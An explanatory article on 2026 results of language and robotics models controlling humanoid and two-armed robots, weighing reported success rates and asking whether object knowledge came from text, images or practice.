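In November 2026, Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a planner controlled a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), it succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts. That number matters because with 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%, whereas 960 in 1,000 would put it between about 95% and 97%.

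Success rates on other tasks rose from a low base. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives a 93% success rate for closing a toolbox lid, up from 0% for the previous model. Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%. The previous model very likely had some information about what a toolbox lid is for.

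General language models can now control robots too, though they were not trained mainly for it. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model made five practice attempts, then tried ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

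Success varied widely between tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks. In 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

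These language models are competitive with systems made for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot controllers across many benchmarks, and general language models hold the first two places. The company has followed five of these benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best system could do a quarter of their tasks reliably, succeeding in at least four out of five attempts. By November, the figure was 43%.

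### Which training did the work?

These results don't establish that models learned what objects can be used for from images or action, because the models had other training too. Google DeepMind's controllers learned from images, text and robot data together, so a controller that hangs up a cup could have learned that cups have handles from any of the three. GPT-6.2 Astra practised in the simulator after all its earlier training. Whatever it learned by acting had to be written to files, because each scored attempt was a fresh run that started from them. If an earlier run had discovered that a box slips unless the robot holds it with both hands, the later run could only read about it.

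The task instructions also state most of the affordances. Artificial Analysis told the models to put the laundry into the washing machine and to water the plants with the kettle. A model could succeed without working out that a kettle can water plants, or fail because it couldn't get a sock through the door, even though it knew what a washing machine is for. In a simulator, programmers also choose the values for the kettle's weight and the floor's friction.

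How a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as what the model has learned. Before the results from the autumn of 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The models had the same knowledge of objects in both cases.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real robot with two arms. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the robot from camera images, and in 25% when it chose among ready-made motions using text descriptions, even though the test with images was harder. The gap may not be due to vision, because the model could use only the ready-made motions when it worked from text, and perhaps none of them suited the object. A fair comparison would let it make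 the same movements in both conditions and change only whether it got a picture or a description.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot contest, describes another set of tests, which removed one kind of information at a time. When a language model was no longer told how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, which could be a single extra failure if there were only ten attempts. The clearer change was in the average number of decisions it needed, which roughly doubled from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of its earlier moves, the model succeeded in two of four layouts of a block-fitting task instead of all four. In the two it failed, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

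In the same contest, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands. It had been able to see the handles all along, and it needed no touch sensor or further practice. 新智元 concludes that such models lack physical common sense, but this one almost certainly had the information that people lift pots by their handles and needed only a short instruction to act on it.
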